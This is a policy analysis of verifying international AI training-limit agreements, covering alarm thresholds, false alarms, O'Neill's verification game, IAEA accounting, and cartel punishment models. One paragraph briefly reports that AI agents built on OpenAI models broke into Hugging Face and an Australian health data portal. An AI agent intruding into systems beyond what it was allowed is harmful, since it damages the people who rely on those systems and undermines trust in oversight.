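Contrition suits cases where a company exceeds a limit by accident. Suppose the limit is 10²⁵ operations and a company plans a run of 9 × 10²⁴, but miscounts and reaches 1.1 × 10²⁵. Its government finds the error in the company's records, reports it, and accepts a penalty.

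In the model, A penalizes B by racing for one review period, which would be an odd remedy in an agreement meant to prevent dangerous training. B could instead make amends by reducing its own training, for example by leaving 2 × 10²⁴ operations of its next allowance unused, twice the size of the overrun. It could also delete the trained model or let A's inspectors hold it. In either case the company's researchers would still know what they had learned from the run, so this kind of amends works best for small overruns that produced nothing new.

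If A mistakes B's new 100-megawatt data center for a violation, B has nothing to apologize for, and an apology would only confirm A's suspicion. B could instead clarify by giving an account of the site's chip-hours, within days if it had kept the records from the start.

Neither procedure settles a disagreement about what the terms forbid. Herrera and Kydd give the Angolan civil war as an example. Nobody disputed that the Soviet Union and Cuba intervened there in the 1970s, but it was unclear whether the rules of détente forbade it. The same problem could arise under an AI agreement if a company trained a model up to the limit and then improved it with a second run that the terms didn't mention. Inspectors could confirm the second run, but someone would still have to decide whether it was a breach. Herrera and Kydd note that the World Trade Organization's dispute procedures reduce this kind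 of ambiguity by identifying which breaches members may retaliate against.

### The US-China incident channel

The United States and China held their first AI dialogue during a round of trade talks, according to a commerce ministry spokesperson in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Soon afterwards, at a summit in Washington in September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to "establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents", in the Chinese foreign ministry's words. They also agreed to hold a regular dialogue about the technology's risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that the White House described the results in similar terms but called the technology "super intelligence".

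The November exchange seems to have produced statements of principle. When the leaders met in Shenzhen on November 19, Xi said that the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to the Xinhua account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day, Bessent described a narrower understanding about military decisions. He said that the two countries' competition over AI would not affect it, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). As of late November 2026, neither government appears to have published operating rules for the channel.

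Much about the channel is still undefined. Stephen Wu, founder of the investment fund Carthage Capital, asked whether the text defines an "incident" and specifies who is at each end of the channel. The China specialist Paul Triolo told VOA that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for notifying each other. He thought the channel would probably need dedicated technical staff, and that whether it lasted would depend on how the two sides protected sensitive information. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected it to deal mainly with accidents that do great damage to people or the economy, such as an AI system mistakenly knocking a hospital offline.

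In 2026, agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and, according to the Australian government, a health data portal in Australia. If American agents broke into Chinese infrastructure in the same way, the incident would resemble an error of execution, and Washington would have to persuade Beijing that nobody had ordered an attack. The researcher Christopher LaRoche wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that it is unclear how either government would persuade the other of this.

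The channel does not cover compliance with a restraint agreement. Neither country has promised the other that it will limit its AI development, so neither can use the channel to report that it exceeded a limit or to clear itself of a suspected violation. A large chip delivery wouldn't count as an incident under any of the definitions these experts suggest. If the two governments later agreed on limits, they could build on the channel's staff and reporting rules, but they would still have to negotiate which records an accused state must show and how quickly it must answer.

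## How strong must the evidence be before a state accuses?

Evidence about compliance comes in degrees. A rival's chip order may be slightly larger than expected or ten times larger, and the records it hands over may explain most of the difference or hardly any of it. A state therefore has to decide how strong the evidence must be before it treats the rival as a violator. This level is its alarm threshold. Moving the threshold requires no new instruments, but it changes how many false alarms and missed detections the state has.

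### Hits and false alarms on one curve

Suppose A's analysts reduce everything they know about B to one suspicion score. The score follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centered on 0 if B complies and on 2.5 if B cheats. The two curves overlap, so no threshold can completely separate cheating from compliance.

| Alarm threshold (score) | False-alarm rate, α | Hit rate, 1 − β | Hit rate with better instruments |
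|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | 20% | 95% | 99.6% |
| 1.64 | 5% | 80% | 97% |
| 2.33 | 1% | 57% | 88% |
| 3.09 | 0.1% | 28% | 66% |

The second row uses the error rates from the worked example. As A raises its threshold, it accuses fewer innocent partners but also catches fewer cheats. Better instruments can reduce both errors. In the last column, a cheater's score averages 3.5 instead of 2.5. A could then catch 97% of violations instead of 80% with the same 5% false-alarm rate, or keep catching 80% and cut false alarms to 0.4%.

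Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold produces a curve. O'Neill (1991), in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, calls it an identification curve, a term from the seismologists who try to tell nuclear tests from earthquakes. At one end the state never accuses, so both rates are zero, and at the other it always accuses, so both are 100%. A worthless test follows the diagonal between these two ends, because it flags the innocent as often as the guilty. A state can move along its curve by changing its threshold, and can raise the whole curve by improving its monitoring.

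O'Neill criticizes officials who rated monitoring systems by their detection rate alone. In 1979 US Defense Secretary Harold Brown described a scale on which a 90% to 100% chance of detecting a violation counted as "high confidence". An agency could get a perfect score on this scale by reporting a violation every time.

### How likely is guilt after an alarm?

A hit rate of 80% doesn't mean that 80% of alarms are correct. The share of correct alarms also depends on how often the other side cheats. If A thought before seeing the evidence that B would cheat with probability q, Bayes' rule gives the probability of guilt after an alarm:

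**P(guilt) = q(1 − β) / [q(1 − β) + (1 − q)α].**

In the worked example, the prior chance that B is cheating is 5%. Over 10,000 reviews, B would cheat at 500 and set off 400 alarms, and comply at the other 9,500 and set off 475. So only 400 of the 875 alarms, about 46%, would be correct. With a prior of 1%, 80 alarms would be correct and 495 false, so an alarm would mean about a 14% chance of guilt.

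An official who had thought B was 50% likely to cheat would be 94% sure of its guilt after the same alarm. O'Neill points out that two groups can therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence without either being irrational. The prior also explains why four out of five alarms were correct in the earlier analysis of tit-for-tat, where the states were racing at 20% of reviews, mostly in retaliation.

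The 46% chance of guilt is an average over weak and strong alarms. With a prior of 5%, a score of 1.64 is just enough to trigger an alarm and means about a 12% chance of guilt, while a score of 3.5 means about 94%. A leader who is told only that there was an alarm, and not the score, is missing most of the useful information.

Demanding near-certainty would leave most violations unanswered. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* mentions 90% as a level of confidence that a verifier might consider enough to confirm compliance. If A wanted the same confidence before accusing B, and started from a prior of 5%, it would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of 171. An ordinary alarm in the worked example has a ratio of 0.80/0.05 = 16. A could raise its alarm threshold until the false-alarm rate α was 0.1%. Its confidence after an alarm would then average 94%, but it would miss 72% of violations.

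A second alarm at the next review would raise the probability of a violation from 46% to 93% if its errors are independent of the first alarm's. If half of all false alarms recur, it would raise the probability only to 57%.

In a search for secret sites, the prior probability that any given building is one is very low. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 megawatts, which counts only buildings labeled as data centers. If an agreement covers smaller facilities, there are more candidates, and each is harder to tell from an ordinary building. Suppose one of 1,000 candidates is a secret site, and a check has an 80% chance of flagging it but also flags 1% of innocent buildings. The check would produce about ten false suspects, and any flagged building would have about a 7% chance of being the secret site. *Mechanisms to Verify International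 Agreements About AI Development* warns that some methods of searching for underground sites may not by themselves distinguish a data center from other construction.

### Ten indicators with small error rates

A government watching AI development would track many indicators, such as chip orders and test scores. If it tracks ten independent indicators, each with a 2% false-alarm rate, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18%. To lower that probability to 5%, it would have to reduce each indicator's rate to about 0.5%.

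It could also require several indicators to agree. Suppose that a cheater sets off each indicator with probability 30%.

| Indicators needed for an alarm | False alarms | Hits |
|---|---|---|
| Any 1 of 10 | 18% | 97% |
| At least 2 | 1.6% | 85% |
| At least 3 | 0.09% | 62% |

Requiring two indicators looks excellent, since it removes more than 90% of the false alarms and loses only 12 percentage points of hits. But the calculation assumes that the indicators are independent, and a chip order, a new building and a rise in power demand are not. If all ten always moved together, they would be equivalent to one indicator with a 2% false alarm rate and a 30% hit rate.

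### Weighing the two errors

The probability of guilt doesn't settle whether to accuse, because the two possible mistakes may have very different costs. Let F be what a state loses by accusing an innocent partner instead of leaving it alone, and M what it loses by ignoring a guilty partner instead of accusing it. In O'Neill's account of the decision, a state compares the expected value of accusing with that of staying silent. This comes down to accusing when

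**P(guilt) > F / (F + M).**

If a missed violation and a false accusation would do equal harm, a state should accuse when it thinks a violation is more than 50% likely. If a missed violation would do nine times as much harm as a false accusation, the threshold falls to 10%.

In the worked example, if A retaliates against an innocent B and both follow tit-for-tat, the echo reduces the agreement's value to A from 40 to 21, so F is 19. If a guilty B would go on racing forever, A would get 0 by racing too and −20 by restraining, so M is 20. A should therefore retaliate when the probability of guilt is above 49%, slightly more than the 46% probability after an average alarm. If the violation could give B a decisive lead, M would be much larger and the threshold lower. A state that could wait for another review before deciding might need stronger evidence to act now.

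This rule also determines the threshold. If a false accusation and a missed violation are equally bad and the prior probability of a violation is 5%, the threshold should be at a likelihood ratio of 19. That corresponds to a score of about 2.4, a false-alarm rate of 0.8% and a hit rate of 53%. The state in the worked example accepts a false-alarm rate of 5%, so it acts as if a missed violation were about seven times as bad as a false accusation.

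A milder response requires less evidence. If an unnecessary question does A 1 unit of harm and failing to ask about a real violation does 20, A should ask whenever it thinks the probability of guilt is above about 5%. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists responses to ambiguous findings in order of severity: requests for clarification, an investigation focused on one organization or site, more intrusive checks than the agreement normally allows, a temporary shutdown of computing clusters, and a penalty imposed in part or with some probability. Partial penalties are meant to deter a state from building up a significant violation out of many ambiguous ones. A shutdown is expensive for an innocent state, so the verifier would demand it only in extreme cases.

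### O'Neill's model

The analysis so far has treated the prior probability of cheating as fixed, but a government has less reason to cheat if it knows its rival has excellent monitoring. O'Neill's model determines the amount of cheating and the response to evidence together.

The game has two players, an Inspectee and an Observer. The Inspectee learns how tempting it finds a successful violation, then decides whether to cheat. The Observer knows only the range of possible temptations. It sees the evidence and decides whether to accuse. In O'Neill's main example, temptation is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, and the payoffs are as follows.

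| Outcome | Observer | Inspectee |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectee complies, Observer stays silent | 1 | 0 |
| Inspectee complies, Observer accuses | 0 | 0 |
| Inspectee cheats, Observer accuses | 0 | −1 |
| Inspectee cheats, Observer stays silent | −1 | Temptation (0 to 1) |

If h is the probability that the Observer accuses a cheater, cheating has an expected payoff of temptation × (1 − h) − h, compared with 0 for complying. The Inspectee therefore cheats when its temptation is above a cut-off of

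**h / (1 − h).**

The Observer gets 0 if it accuses. If it stays silent, it gets 1 when the Inspectee is innocent and −1 when the Inspectee is guilty, so the Observer should accuse when the probability of guilt is above 50%.

O'Neill looks for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player would gain by switching, even if it knew the other's strategy. He proves that exactly one exists. For simplicity, his examples use a test with only two readings, "guilty" and "innocent".

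Suppose the test returns "guilty" for 76% of cheaters and 10% of compliers. If the Observer accused after every guilty reading, the Inspectee would cheat only if its temptation exceeded a cut-off of 0.76/0.24, or about 3.2. No temptation is that high, so the Inspectee would never cheat. Every guilty reading would then be false, and the Observer would do better to stay silent. But if the Observer always stayed silent, the Inspectee would almost always cheat. In equilibrium, the Observer accuses after 62% of guilty readings. A cheater then has a 47% chance of being accused, the cut-off is 0.88, and the Inspectee cheats 12% of the time.

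(Governments don't normally accuse at random. With evidence in many degrees, the Observer would simply set a threshold, and the strength of the evidence would decide which cases led to an accusation.)

### Why a better test can leave more doubt

O'Neill compares this test with a cruder one that reads "guilty" for 30% of cheaters and 20% of compliers.

| | Original test | Improved test |
|---|---|---|
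| Guilty reading if the Inspectee cheated | 30% | 76% |
| Guilty reading if it complied | 20% | 10% |
| Probability of cheating | 53% | 12% |
| Probability of guilt after a guilty reading | 63% | 50% |
| Probability of guilt after an innocent reading | 50% | 3% |

The improved test makes fewer errors of both kinds and deters most cheating. Yet after a guilty reading, the Observer is less sure that the state cheated than with the old test. The reading is much stronger evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 7.6 instead of 1.5. But the Observer also knows that few states would cheat against such a good test, and this lowers the prior probability of cheating by more than the stronger evidence can make up for.

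The better test deters cheating only if the Inspectee knows about it. Suppose the Observer introduced it in secret, so the Inspectee still cheated 53% of the time. A guilty reading would then mean a 90% chance of guilt. The evidence would be far less ambiguous, but the Inspectee would cheat more than four times as often as it would if it knew about the test.

After a guilty reading on the improved test, the Observer sometimes accuses and sometimes doesn't. That makes sense only if both choices are equally good, which with these payoffs happens when the probability of guilt is exactly 50%. If the Observer considered a missed violation ten times as bad as a false accusation, the choices would be equally good at 9%, so a guilty reading would mean only a 9% chance of guilt. The same test would then reduce cheating to about 1%.

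O'Neill puts the Observer's expected benefit at 0.73 with the original test and 0.89 with the improved one, but the payoffs he lists give 0 and 0.77. His figures seem to assign +1 instead of −1 to a violation that the Observer ignores. The correction strengthens his main conclusion, because it means the original test doesn't help the Observer, who could do just as well by accusing every time.

If the Observer could commit in advance to accusing after about two thirds of the improved test's guilty readings, it could deter all cheating and raise its expected benefit to about 0.93. With no one cheating, every accusation would be false, but the Observer would still have to make it. O'Neill doubts that a government would carry out such a threat unless something forced it to. A restraint agreement with automatic penalties might do so, but its members would have to accept penalties for states that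 were almost certainly innocent.

### When a better test leads to more cheating

In O'Neill's second example, an improved test halves false alarms, from 20% of compliers to 10%, and detects slightly more cheaters, 46% instead of 44%. Yet cheating rises from 12.5% to 14.3%.

The results imply that the Observer considers a missed violation ten times as bad as a false accusation, and so accuses when the probability of guilt is above 9%. With the original test, it accuses after every guilty reading and about 5% of innocent ones, because an innocent reading is only weak evidence of innocence. With the improved test, an innocent reading is stronger evidence, so the Observer almost never accuses after one. Its overall false-alarm rate falls from 24% to 10%, but its chance of accusing a cheater also falls, from 46.7% to 46.2%, which makes cheating slightly more attractive.

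O'Neill calls such a test "sluggish", meaning it works best for an observer that is slow to accuse. He gives the example of a seismic network whose operators may drill for radioactivity wherever it signals a possible nuclear explosion. Drilling would remove nearly all false alarms, but it couldn't find explosions the network missed.

He concludes that both governments still prefer the improved test. For the Observer, this conclusion appears to depend on the same sign error. Under either test, the Observer is sometimes willing to accuse after an innocent reading. It could therefore do equally well by always accusing, so the improvement does not benefit it. The example still shows that reducing false alarms can lead to more cheating.

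O'Neill also asks what happens when a violation becomes harder to carry out. In 1979 an American satellite recorded a flash near southern Africa that looked like a nuclear explosion. Some argued that a test was unlikely because the ocean there is especially rough, but a tester might also have been more confident of escaping blame in an unlikely location. In the model, the added difficulty always makes cheating less likely, and the Observer demands more evidence before it accuses.

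His model is deliberately simple. The players meet only once, the Observer can't cheat, and in these examples false accusations don't hurt the Inspectee. If they did, complying would be less attractive and false alarms would weaken deterrence, as they do in the repeated game.

### The demand for unambiguous evidence

O'Neill was responding to officials in the Reagan administration who wanted to remove as much doubt as possible from arms control. In 1981 Eugene Rostow, the director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, promised to seek provisions that would "limit the likelihood of ambiguous situations developing". A presidential commission later called for agreements under which evidence of a major violation would be clear enough for the government to decide on a response. Reagan told Congress in 1985 that strict compliance with every provision was fundamental.

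O'Neill replies that officials should judge a monitoring system by how well it discourages cheating and prevents false accusations, not by how easy it makes their decisions. He prefers the standard of the Kennedy, Nixon and Carter administrations, under which verification had to allow a timely response to militarily significant cheating. He also doubts that better technology would remove ambiguity. With more sensitive instruments, governments may argue about the details of missiles instead of their number, and they may sign broader treaties that are harder to verify. He argues that demanding certainty while treating every provision as essential could block worthwhile agreements. By his count, six of the administration's twelve alleged Soviet violations were mainly disputes about facts.

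The officials' demand is more reasonable if a government must persuade others before it can act. A 50% chance of guilt might justify retaliation in O'Neill's model, where the Observer has nobody to convince, but it would probably not persuade a skeptical ally to join in sanctions. Even so, the example of the secret test shows why the clarity of the evidence is a poor measure of a monitoring system. The evidence is clear partly because the system fails to deter violations.

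### Tolerance in repeated play

States in a restraint agreement have a stronger reason not to act on weak evidence, because one false accusation can start a cycle of retaliation. Under generous tit-for-tat, a state ignores some alarms at random, so it ignores strong evidence as often as weak evidence. If it instead sets a higher threshold for accusing, it ignores only the weak evidence.

In the worked example, forgiving a third of apparent violations at random leaves a cheater with an expected loss of 1.4. Strict tit-for-tat deters just as well if A and B raise their alarm thresholds from 1.64 to 2.48, which lowers the false-alarm rate α to 0.65% and the hit rate to 51%. Each state then restrains at almost 99% of reviews, compared with 93% under random forgiveness. Both restrain at 97% of reviews, compared with 87%.

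This comparison assumes that retaliation is as easy to overlook as cheating. If states announce their retaliation, a higher threshold makes echoes rarer but doesn't end them, so some forgiveness is still necessary. A cheater that knows the threshold might also keep its violations just below it.

In *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control*, the political scientist George Downs and the statistician David Rocke study a similar problem in arms races. They define tacit bargaining as an attempt to influence another state's policy through actions instead of diplomatic exchanges. For example, the physicist Richard Garwin proposed in 1985 that the United States temporarily halve its strategic forces and invite the Soviet Union to do the same within six weeks. Such a gesture works only if the other side sees and understands it. Downs, Rocke and Siverson's earlier *Arms Races and Cooperation* examined how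 imperfect intelligence, deliberate misrepresentation, and problems of interpretation and control complicate efforts to slow an arms race.

Downs and Rocke simulated a state that must decide how large a cooperative gesture to make without knowing how its rival will behave. The rival might match the gesture, continue its buildup regardless, or respond cautiously with a smaller gesture. They tested seven strategies against these three types of rival and included a bias in the states' perceptions. They write that a larger bias would make tacit bargaining almost impossible, and that assuming a smaller one would be historically naive.

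A small bias can do a lot of damage when it repeats. Suppose two states start with equal stocks of AI chips and take turns matching each other, but each overestimates the other's stock by 10%. After ten turns, the state that moved last has 2.6 times its original stock, although both only wanted to keep up. If each ignored differences of up to 10%, the buildup wouldn't start. But if they measured that tolerance from the other side's previous stock, a cheater could add 9% at every review. They would do better to measure it from a fixed limit in the agreement.

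*Tacit Bargaining, Arms Races, and Arms Control* (Downs and Rocke, 1990) applies these ideas to maintaining treaties. States keep bargaining tacitly after they sign a formal agreement, since they still signal to each other through what they build and how they respond to suspicious behavior.

### False alarms in nuclear accounting

The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects civilian nuclear plants to check that states aren't diverting material to weapons. It needs an alarm threshold because a plant's measurements never match its records exactly, even when nothing has been diverted. The difference is called material unaccounted for. Inspectors estimate its standard deviation, σ, from the plant's measurement errors and test whether the observed difference is too large to come from those errors alone.

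The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) describes typical limits of two or three standard deviations on either side of zero. If errors follow a bell curve, a compliant plant will exceed the limit of two about 4.6% of the time and the limit of three about 0.3%. Before it tests the data, the agency chooses a false-alarm probability, generally a low one such as 1%, to limit the number of false anomalies it must investigate.

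How many more diversions inspectors miss as a result depends on the measurements. The agency uses 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount needed for a first bomb. Suppose a plant loses that much and inspectors test only for losses.

| Measurement error, σ | Chance of detection with 1% false alarms | Chance of detection with 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 2 kg | 95% | 99% |
| 4 kg | 37% | 64% |
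| 8 kg | 9% | 26% |

A plant that measures 800 kilograms of plutonium with a standard error of 1% would be in the last row. No threshold makes the test good for such a plant, so inspectors need better measurements or other evidence, such as seals and cameras. The IAEA acknowledges that a state could hide a diversion within the measurement error of a plant that is large or poorly measured.

Chip-hour accounts would have the same weakness. At the 70,000-chip data center discussed earlier, a run of 10²⁵ operations would use about 4.6% of the chip-hours in a quarter. If the accounts had a standard error of 2%, a test with a 1% false-alarm rate would catch such a run about half the time.

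The IAEA also decides how thoroughly to inspect. If a plant has N containers and a diverter would have to empty D of them, inspectors who accept a probability β of missing all D check about N(1 − β^(1/D)) containers. With 200 containers and D = 8, they would check 6, 17 or 51 for a 20%, 50% or 90% chance of finding at least one empty container. These probabilities are the agency's usual low, medium and high levels of verification.

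A large discrepancy between an inspector's measurement and the operator's declaration leads to further investigation, but it isn't yet an accusation. Possible cases of non-compliance go to the agency's Board of Governors, which decides what action to take.

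## How long should punishment last if the alarm is probably false?

O'Neill's model has a puzzle that also arises in repeated agreements. If the threat of punishment deters all cheating, every alarm is false. But if two states ignore their alarms, each can gain by cheating.

The two states therefore have to act on alarms they think are probably false, and the damage this does depends largely on how long the punishment lasts. Economists studied the same problem in the 1980s in cartels, which are groups of firms that agree to limit production to keep prices high.

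### Price wars without a cheater

Each firm in a cartel gains when the others limit their output, but it can also gain by producing more itself. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models a cartel whose firms can see the market price but not each other's output. A low price may mean that a firm has produced too much, or just that customers wanted less.

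The firms agree on a trigger price. If the market price falls below it, they all produce at ordinary competitive levels for a fixed number of periods, whatever happens to the price in the meantime. Then they restrict output again.

A firm tempted to produce more has to weigh the extra profit now against a higher chance of setting off a price war. With a suitable trigger price and length of punishment, the extra profit isn't worth the risk, so no firm cheats. Weak demand therefore causes every price war, and because all the firms know this, a low price doesn't change their opinion of one another.

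The firms take part in the price war anyway. A firm that held back while the others competed would only lose money, just as a state that restrains itself while its partner races gets −1 instead of 0. The firms also know that if low prices had no consequences, holding back would stop being worthwhile in normal periods.

In Green and Porter's model, repeated price wars are a normal part of a working cartel, though observers had usually taken them as a sign that the cartel was failing. An AI agreement that both sides suspended for three months every few years might also look like a failure, even if the suspensions were the reason it lasted.

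The model assumes stable conditions and public evidence, and a restraint agreement might have neither. Green and Porter also assume that firms can't single out a suspect, so a price war hurts everyone. Two states are in much the same position if the penalty for an alarm is that both resume development.

### Choosing the number of reviews

The calculation below is this reference's own adaptation of the model to the worked example. At each review, inspectors give both states one public verdict of either violation or no violation. They report a violation with probability α if both states complied, and with probability 1 − β if one cheated. After a verdict of violation, both states resume AI development for N reviews, getting 0 each time, and ignore any further verdicts during that period. Then both restrain again.

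Let V be the total value of the agreement to each state at the start of a normal review. The state gets b − c now. If there is no alarm, the next review is also normal. If there is one, the state has to wait N extra reviews for the agreement to resume:

V = (b − c) + δ[(1 − α)V + αδᴺV].

Solving for V and multiplying by 1 − δ gives the average value per review:

**v = (1 − δ)(b − c) / [1 − δ + δα(1 − δᴺ)].**

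A state that cheats once gains c. It also raises the probability of an alarm from α to 1 − β, and the alarm would cost it δ(1 − δᴺ)V. Restraint is therefore worth keeping if

**(1 − δ)c ≤ δ(1 − α − β)(1 − δᴺ)v.**

The results below use b = 3, c = 1, δ = 0.95 and α = 0.05. The second column compares v with 2, the value of full cooperation without errors. Cheating once brings a gain of 1, so a punishment deters it only if the expected loss is at least 1.

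| Punishment after each alarm | Value kept | Expected loss from cheating once (80% hit rate) | Expected loss from cheating once (30% hit rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 review | 95% | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| 2 reviews | 92% | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| 3 reviews | 88% | 3.6 | 1.2 |
| 8 reviews | 76% | 7.3 | 2.4 |
| Permanent | 51% | 14.6 | 4.9 |

If inspectors catch 80% of violations, resuming development for one three-month review period is enough to deter cheating. On average, a false alarm would cause such an interruption after about five years of restraint. Permanent punishment would be a threat more than ten times as strong, but deterrence doesn't require the extra strength, and the same false alarm would end the agreement and destroy almost half its value.

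If inspectors catch only 30% of cheating, the states need punishment that lasts three reviews, and they keep 88% of the value. Strict tit-for-tat can't deter cheating at all with such poor detection, so longer punishment can partly make up for weak instruments. But if inspectors catch less than about 10%, even permanent punishment fails, because an alarm is then hardly more likely after cheating than after compliance.

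If the gain from racing turned out to be 2 instead of 1, punishment would have to last four reviews, or a full year, instead of one, even with an 80% hit rate. Punishing for two reviews instead of one would be a reasonable precaution against a bad guess, since it would nearly double a cheater's expected loss while lowering the agreement's value by only another four percentage points.

Assuming a single verdict slightly overstates the value of fixed punishments. In the earlier calculations, each state judged the other separately, so there were two chances for a false alarm at every review. If either of two public verdicts could start the punishment, a one-review punishment would keep 92% of the value. The agreement would be worth about 37 to each state, compared with 33 under strict tit-for-tat and 38 under generous tit-for-tat with g = 1/3.

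So a fixed punishment doesn't clearly produce more value than random forgiveness. Its main advantage is a known end date. Neither side treats resumed development during the punishment as a new offense, so retaliation doesn't echo back and forth, even if both states announce what they are doing. But this works only if the evidence is public.

### Severe and rare, or mild and frequent?

Green and Porter assume one particular kind of price war, while Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1986), in *Optimal Cartel Equilibria with Imperfect Monitoring*, look for the best possible arrangement. According to a later account by Pearce, quoted in *green porter model and aps1986* (2010), that arrangement needs only two equilibria, the best and the worst. After one period of the best equilibrium, the firms look at the evidence and either start it again or begin the worst one.

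It is more efficient to wait for very strong evidence and then punish severely than to punish mildly and more often. To deter equally well, a milder punishment must follow more alarms, so firms have to act on weaker evidence, which is worse at separating good behavior from bad.

In the worked example, permanent racing is the worst equilibrium, because a state can always get at least 0 by racing. Suppose the two states abandon the agreement forever, but only after a suspicion score so high that a compliant partner would produce it in one review in 200,000. They would miss more than 97% of violations, but a 2.6% chance of losing an agreement worth 40 is just enough to outweigh the gain of 1 from a violation. The states would also keep more than 99.9% of the value of full cooperation.

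No government should rely on that figure. It depends on the far end of a bell curve, and nobody could measure a false alarm rate as low as one in 200,000 reviews. If the real rate were 1%, permanent punishment would leave the states with only 84% of the full value, while a one-review punishment would leave them with 99%. Short punishments are safer when states are unsure how often their instruments go wrong, as the parties to a first AI agreement surely would be.

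### The railway cartel

Green and Porter thought that the American rail freight industry of the 1880s fitted their model well. Railroads carrying freight east from Chicago had formed a cartel, the Joint Executive Committee. In *A Study of Cartel Stability*, Porter used weekly data on the cartel from 1880 to 1886 to test whether prices had switched between cooperative and competitive periods. He rejected the hypothesis that changes in demand and costs alone explained the movements in prices and quantities.

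Green and Porter give an illustration with parameters close to Porter's estimates. Each normal week has a 2.5% chance of a price low enough to trigger a price war, which then lasts ten weeks. The firms would have about one price war a year and spend a fifth of their time punishing each other, compared with less than 5% in the worked example with a one-review punishment.

Porter's result is good evidence that the cartel alternated between cooperation and competition, but weaker evidence that false alarms were the reason. Ellison (1994), in *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee*, found "some support" for Green and Porter's theory when he tested it against a rival explanation of price wars. He also looked for signs that firms had secretly cut prices. If they had, some of the alarms were true, whereas in Green and Porter's model nobody cheats.

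*The JEC Revisited* suggests another explanation, which is that large debts made the railroads less likely to keep to their agreement. It compares them with the express companies, which were all creditors and whose cartel in the same period had no breakdowns. The railroads' cooperation also tended to fail when shipping on the Great Lakes and canals was unusually cheap for the season. The railroads could presumably see those prices, so they may have known more about why demand had fallen than the firms in the model do.

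### Trade agreements and tolerated violations

In *Optimal Imperfection?* (1995), Downs and Rocke apply this kind of model to trade agreements. A government can't see everything its partners do to protect their industries, and it doesn't know how hard its own industries will press for protection in future. If the punishment were severe enough to prevent every violation, governments would have to keep their promises even when that was politically ruinous, and some might refuse to sign. Downs and Rocke argue that a limited punishment can be better because it prevents most violations but lets a government under exceptional pressure break the terms and accept the punishment.

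This makes sense for a tariff on steel. It is riskier for AI, because a government might be most tempted to break a training limit when it expected a very large advance. The tolerated violations might then be rare but the most dangerous. The idea is easier to apply to small overruns.

*Optimal Design of Trade Agreements in the Presence of Renegotiation* (Maggi and Staiger, 2011) compares two ways to let a government out of a promise. The government needs its partner's consent under a property rule, but can break the promise by paying set damages under a liability rule. Maggi and Staiger find that the liability rule is better when the joint benefits of free trade are very uncertain. The benefits of restraining AI are also very uncertain, but damages would be a poor remedy once a dangerous model exists.

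States could reduce the temptation to cheat instead of making punishments milder. Green and Porter mention an earlier result of Porter's that firms may do better if, in normal periods, they produce slightly more than the amount that would maximize their joint profit. They then have less to gain by cheating and need fewer or shorter price wars. The parties to an AI agreement could similarly set the training limit a little higher than they would ideally like.

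Taken too far, this would leave an agreement that nobody breaks because it forbids almost nothing. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) suspect that many treaties have excellent compliance because they require little more than states would have done anyway. A long record without punishments may therefore be weak evidence that a demanding agreement could do without them.

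### The temptation to call it off

The main objection to punishing a state that is probably innocent is that both sides would rather not. Suppose inspectors report a violation and neither government believes it. If the punishment lasts one review, each state loses 1.9 compared with ignoring the verdict. Each loses 5.0 if it lasts three reviews, and 20.5, the entire remaining value of the agreement, if it is permanent. If the two governments agreed to waive the punishment, they would have the same reason to waive it after the next alarm, and a government thinking about cheating would expect that. A state would gain by cheating if the two governments waived more than about a quarter of their one-review punishments.

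Green and Porter's point about incentives explains why firms can't disregard every low price, but two governments could still make an exception and promise that it is the last one. The railway cartel seems to have often bargained this way, since *The JEC Revisited* mentions frequent breakdowns followed by attempts to agree on new terms.

Short punishments help here, because there is less to gain by canceling them. An agreement could also make punishment automatic, so that the limits lapse for three months after a verdict unless both governments act to keep them. Similarly, under World Trade Organization rules, if the loser of a case doesn't comply, the organization grants the winner's request to retaliate unless every member, including the winner, agrees to refuse it. Such a rule prevents the accused from blocking the penalty, but it does less to prevent renegotiation when both sides want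 to cancel. The two governments could still suspend the rule, although they would have to do so openly and before the deadline.

Another way is to give one side a reason to insist on the punishment. In *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (1989), Farrell and Maskin study agreements that are renegotiation-proof, meaning roughly that the two sides never both want to replace a punishment with something else in the agreement. Joint racing fails this test because it hurts both sides. A one-sided punishment, as in contrite tit-for-tat, can pass because the side that races for a review period gains from the punishment and doesn't want to cancel it.

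In the worked example, with a separate public verdict on each state, one-sided punishments would keep 96% of the full value, compared with 92% for joint racing. The expected loss from cheating once would rise from 1.2 to 2.0. (This calculation is also this reference's own, and assumes that simultaneous accusations against both states cancel out.) The accused might still offer something in return for a waiver, such as a temporary cut in its own training limit. That would be a good outcome, since the accused would give something up and nobody would resume development.

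However, the verdicts would have to come from neutral inspectors, as they would under contrite tit-for-tat. An innocent government would also have to explain to its public why it had to stop training for three months, while its rival trained new models, over a finding that neither government believed. The rival would keep those models after the punishment ended, so the punishment could not be fully undone.

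### Responses in proportion to the evidence

A penalty is easier to defend if it depends on the strength of the evidence. Green and Porter note that a cartel could make a price war longer if the price had fallen further below the trigger. A restraint agreement could similarly match its response to the size of the score. In the worked example, a bell-curve score of 1.64 sets off an alarm. If the score was between 1.64 and 2.33, the states could ask questions and keep restraining development. If it was above 2.33, both states could resume development for two reviews.

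| Response | Value kept | Expected loss from cheating once |
|---|---|---|
| One review of punishment for any score above 1.64 | 95% | 1.4 |
| Questions up to 2.33, then two reviews of punishment | 98% | 2.0 |

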